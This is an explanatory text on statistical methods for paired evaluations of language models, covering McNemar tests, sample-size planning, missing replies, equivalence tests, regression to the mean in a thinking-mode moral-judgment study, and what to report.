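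With many changed items, software often replaces the exact coin-toss calculation with an approximation, and the two can disagree near the usual 5% cutoff. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compares two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items and gets p = 0.049 with the approximation and p = 0.054 with the exact test. The experimenter should choose which test to use before seeing the results.

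A report needs a confidence interval as well as a p-value, because a p-value doesn't show how large the effect might be. The interval can be computed by scoring each item +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. If 12% of 390 items are gains and 6% are losses, the average is 0.06, or 6 percentage points, and the variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.176. The standard error is √(0.176/390), or 2.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 10.2 points.

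The paired bootstrap produces a similar interval by simulation. Software draws 390 items at random from the original 390, allowing repeats and keeping each item's two results together, then calculates the difference between the arms. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Moghe and Chin resampled puzzles this way to get their interval for removing the think tool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where the formula works well. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated outcomes, such as the share of an effect that passes through the trace.

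### Choosing the number of items

Suppose an experimenter expects a scratchpad to raise accuracy from 60% to 66%, with 12% of items changing from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. They want an 80% chance of detecting this effect (the power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. These two choices correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84. In a paired design, the number of items is:

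n = [1.96 × √0.18 + 0.84 × √(0.18 − 0.06²)]² / 0.06² ≈ 390

If each arm answers a different random set of questions, the number per arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.06² ≈ 1,010

The paired design therefore needs about 780 replies and the independent one about 2,020. This difference depends on how many answers change. If 24% of items were gains and 18% losses, the net effect would still be 6 points, but the paired design would need about 910 items, or 1,820 replies. A pilot can estimate the share of items whose answers change.

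*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses a similar formula in reverse to find the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect. In one of its comparisons, 35 of 200 items changed, 18 one way and 17 the other. With that many changes, a difference must be at least 8.3 points for a 200-item experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size that many calculators give for two independent groups and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the arms, which gives about half the items needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, three common formulas and tools used this way give 515 items, while the correct number is 1,028.

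### More samples or more items

An experimenter can also run each item several times in each arm and average the results. This reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, but not the noise from the choice of questions. With K samples per item in each arm, the variance of the measured effect is:

(variance between items + variance between answers / K) / number of items

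In the example above, suppose each source contributes half of the 0.176. Taking four samples per item would reduce the number of items needed from 390 to about 240, but the experiment would take about 1,920 replies instead of 780. Even with unlimited samples per item, it would still need about 195 items. When new items are easy to get, it is better to use a fixed number of replies on more items than on repeated samples.

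Repeated sampling helps more when there are few questions, as in a competition with 30 problems a year. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same questions, variation between answers to the same question usually exceeds variation between questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, averaging many samples reduced the difference needed for a significant result from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

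With ten samples for each of 100 questions, the experimenter should average the samples for each question and compare the 100 averages, rather than treat the data as 1,000 questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more between questions.

### Related items

The same problem arises when several questions concern one passage, or when a scenario appears in several versions. Five questions about one passage provide less information than five about different passages if the scratchpad tends to help with all of them or none. Miller found that allowing for such clusters made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

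A planning formula multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average cluster size and r is the correlation of the effect within a cluster. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises from 390 items to about 700. The bootstrap should resample whole passages instead of single questions.

Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same cluster matters when clusters are large. Kotawala compared two neighboring models on a leaderboard whose 12,032 questions fell into 14 subjects. If the questions were treated as independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the gap between the models. Treating subjects as clusters raised this to 13,621, although the correlation within subjects was only 0.036. The larger figure is appropriate if the result should hold for new subjects, and the smaller one may be enough if only these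 14 matter.

### Refusals, truncated replies and unreadable answers

A reply may contain no usable answer because the model refused, ran out of tokens or wrote something the scoring program couldn't read. These failures are often more common in one arm. The following results for 400 items are invented:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Truncated | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scratchpad | 240 | 144 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
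| Scratchpad | 256 | 84 | 20 | 36 | 4 |

If the experimenter counts every item, the scratchpad raises accuracy from 60% to 64%, a gain of 4 points. Dropping replies with no answer changes these figures to 62.5% and 75.3%, a gain of about 13 points. Dropping an item from both arms when either reply has no answer keeps the questions matched, but it still removes the questions on which the scratchpad arm reached its length limit.

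The experimenter can show how much the missing answers could matter by filling them in at both extremes. If all the missing answers were right without a scratchpad and wrong with one, the gain would be 0 points, and in the opposite case it would be 19. *AMEL* (2026) applies this method to 84,088 replies, of which 7% were unreadable, though the rate varied by condition. Its main effect had the same direction at both extremes, but the size remained uncertain. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) uses a simpler method, reporting two scores for each condition, one counting truncated replies as failures and the other counting them as correct.

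Refusals need their own column because they are responses, and in a test of safety or moral judgment they may be the main outcome. Truncation needs a separate check because a program can often find an answer in an unfinished reply. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes an AI judge that hit its token limit in 63% of 2,000 replies, although the software still extracted a verdict from them. The researchers discarded an entire pilot for the same project, in which between 50% and 53% of answers hit the limit when the prompt included extra context, compared with 39% when it didn't.

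Missing replies can easily distort a comparison by more than the effect being measured. In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested models on science problems with reasoning on and off, and found that turning it on added less than 5 points for the most capable models. But only 77% of the study's 10,926 calls returned a valid response. A modest difference in missing replies between the two conditions could create or hide a 5-point effect.

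The scoring program can change results just as much. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for finding the answer in a fixed set of replies to GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. Researchers should use the same rule for both arms and check a sample of replies from each by hand.

### Claims of no effect

An ablation with few items would often find a 1-point difference with a p-value of 0.6 even if the true effect were 5 points, so such a result doesn't show that the scratchpad had no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

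An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, say 3 points in either direction, based on what difference would change a decision. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the effect is +3 or more and one against the hypothesis that it is −3 or less. The arms count as equivalent only if both hypotheses are rejected. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). An interval from −1 to +2 passes, but one from −2 to +4 fails because it extends past +3.

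Small margins take many items. If 18% of answers change, with gains and losses equally common, the number needed for 80% power is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.18 / 0.03² ≈ 1,710

A 6-point margin would need about 430 items. Singh's planning tables use 0.84 where they should use 1.282. The test has to reject on both sides, so the 20% risk of failure is split between two ways of failing. With Singh's constant, power is only 60% when there is no true difference. For a 2-point margin with 12% of answers changing, the tables give 1,855 items, but 80% power takes about 2,570.

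An effect can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on Korean and English puzzles, found significant language differences for four models but classed their performance in the two languages as equivalent, because no difference exceeded 4.8 points and the margin was 10. That margin is wide, and many developers would care about a loss of nearly 5 points.

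The equivalence test in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows two other weaknesses. It used only three run averages per condition, because the team had kept each item's results but not linked them across conditions. Its margin of 5 points also equaled the size of the effect it was meant to rule out, as the paper acknowledges.

A scratchpad can change which items a model gets right without changing its overall accuracy. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between original models and compressed versions. The two scored exactly the same in 145 comparisons, but got different items right in 128 of those. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems on one run and 8 on a second run under the same conditions, but gave the same verdict both times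 on only 11 of the 18. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends running one arm twice, which shows how many answers to expect to change when the conditions stay the same.

### Moral judgments in five models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, a May 2026 study by Sai Sourabh Madur, raises most of these issues. Madur gave five models 100 scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one. Each model judged each scenario three times in an "instant" mode, with reasoning off or minimal, and three times in thinking mode. The majority judgment in each mode was the model's verdict.

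| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

Claude hardly reasoned, so its 1% is weak evidence of how longer deliberation would affect it. Because the prompt called for the verdict before the reasons, visible reasoning could not influence the verdict in instant mode.

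The percentages also need to be compared with ordinary variation in the models' judgments. Within each arm, a model's three judgments disagreed on between 0 and 7 of the scenarios. In the worst case, these were scenarios on which the model chose between two verdicts at random, with equal probability. Three random verdicts disagree 75% of the time, and two sets of three have different majorities 50% of the time. Seven disagreements would then correspond to about 7 × 0.50/0.75 = 4.7 changed verdicts with no change of mode. The 8% and 9% figures are probably more than noise, the 6% figure is borderline, and the 1% figures are no evidence of an effect.

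The rate at which verdicts change also doesn't show the direction of the changes. If eight of Qwen's nine changed verdicts went from "not permissible" to "permissible", McNemar's test would give p = 0.04, but if only five did, there would be no sign of a shift.

Madur also reports that thinking substantially reduced inconsistency when scenarios differed only in a person's demographic details. Of only ten such groups of scenarios, the number with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and it didn't change for the other two models. Even if thinking made no group inconsistent, these four improvements would give p = 0.125, which is too weak to support the study's advice to turn thinking on for fairness.

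### Why agreement rises on disputed scenarios

Overall agreement between the five models barely changed with thinking on. Madur therefore looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which the models had disagreed in instant mode. On these, an average of 5.4 of the ten model pairs agreed in instant mode and 6.7 in thinking mode, which Madur describes as a modest narrowing of disagreement.

Selecting those scenarios made a rise likely even if thinking had no effect. A four-to-one split leaves six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split leaves four, so no selected scenario could score above six in instant mode, but it could score ten in thinking mode. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which items chosen for an extreme measurement tend to look less extreme when measured again. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton,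 who noticed that tall parents had children who were, on average, shorter than themselves.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 scenarios and thinking changes nothing. All five models always agree on 67 of them. On another 24, four models always agree and the fifth chooses between two answers at random, with equal probability. On the remaining nine, the models split the same way every time.

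| Type of scenario | Disputed in the first run | Agreeing pairs, first run | Agreeing pairs, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agree, one tosses a coin | 12 of 24 | 6 | 8 on average |
| Stable four-to-one split | 3 of 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable three-to-two split | 6 of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All disputed scenarios | 21 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Agreement on the disputed scenarios rises from 5.4 to 6.6 although nothing has changed. About six of the 12 coin-toss scenarios that looked unanimous the first time become disputed. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement stays the same on average.

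The invented noise level fits the study's figures, but the real data give a more direct estimate of regression to the mean. With thinking on, four of the 79 unanimous scenarios became four-to-one splits, losing 16 agreeing pairs in total. If thinking had no effect, the disputed scenarios should gain about as many pairs as the unanimous ones lose. The 21 disputed scenarios gained about 1.3 pairs each, or 27 in total. Regression could well explain about 16 of those 27, which is most of the apparent narrowing, though four scenarios are too few for a precise estimate. The remaining net gain is 11 pairs out of 1,000.

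An experimenter can avoid this problem by selecting the disputed scenarios with one set of instant-mode samples and comparing a fresh set with thinking mode. In the invented example, the fresh instant-mode run would also average 6.6, so the estimated effect would correctly be zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) splits existing samples in half, selects on one half and measures on the other, then swaps the halves and averages over many random splits. Madur's three samples per arm are too few to split well, but the whole experiment cost about $30, so a fresh run would have been cheap. Madur also suggests fixing a set of hard cases in advance, which works because chance results then can't affect the choice.

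Picking the best-scoring prompt or model creates the same bias. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), the model that ranked first on half the tasks in a software-engineering benchmark scored an average of 2 points lower on the other half.

Selection can also happen without anyone choosing items. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model's wrong answers to the same problem coincide, which requires at least two wrong answers. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had 25 such problems with thinking on and 117 with it off, so the two arms covered different sets of problems, presumably harder ones with thinking on. When Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both arms, wrong answers still coincided more often with thinking on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

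### Correcting for many tests

For the rise in agreement on disputed scenarios, Madur reports p = 0.026 but adds that the analysis involved about 20 comparisons. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 here, which the result doesn't meet. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

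Madur also reports that a different measure of agreement on the disputed scenarios rose by 0.15, but with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.36. Three of the 21 scenarios were versions of the same case, and Madur found that grouping them raised the p-value to 0.038. None of these adjustments removes the bias from selecting the scenarios, because they address random error, while the selection pushes the result in one direction.

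A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every test that could have produced the headline result. Althoubi compared confidence-weighted voting with plain majority voting in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and corrected for all 280 together. An earlier version corrected within each model, which Althoubi says was about six times too lenient. Correction also raises the number of items needed. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests multiplies it by 2.11, so the 390 items in the earlier example would become about 820. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this increase.

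### What to report

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* is a good model for reporting tests. It gives an exact McNemar test and an interval for each paired difference, and applies Holm's method both to all 40 tests and to the 28 that the team had planned in writing. It labels the rest exploratory. Singh asks researchers who claim equivalence to state the margin, the paired test, the share of answers that changed, and the achieved and required sample sizes, and to release results for every item.

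To repeat or judge a scratchpad ablation, another team needs the following facts:

- **Models and settings:** exact model versions, provider, dates of the runs, full prompts and templates, thinking setting, effort, token budget, output limit and temperature in each arm.
- **Items:** their source and number, how the experimenter selected them, which ones are related, and the number of samples per item in each arm.
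- **Manipulation checks:** the distribution of reasoning tokens in each arm, and how often reasoning leaked into visible answers, with the method used to detect it.
- **Outcomes by arm:** counts of correct, wrong, refused, truncated and unreadable replies, the scoring rule, and the result with missing answers filled in at both extremes.
- **The paired result:** the number of items that changed in each direction, the difference with its interval, the test, and whether the analysis allowed for related items.
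- **Plans:** the smallest effect of interest, the sample-size calculation, the main comparison, the number of other tests and the correction applied, with anything added later marked as exploratory.
- **Training, if it varied:** the starting checkpoint, what the graders could read, which tokens the updates affected, the random seeds, and the result of every run.
- **Data:** replies and scores for every item, with the same item labels in every arm, and the traces where the provider exposes them.
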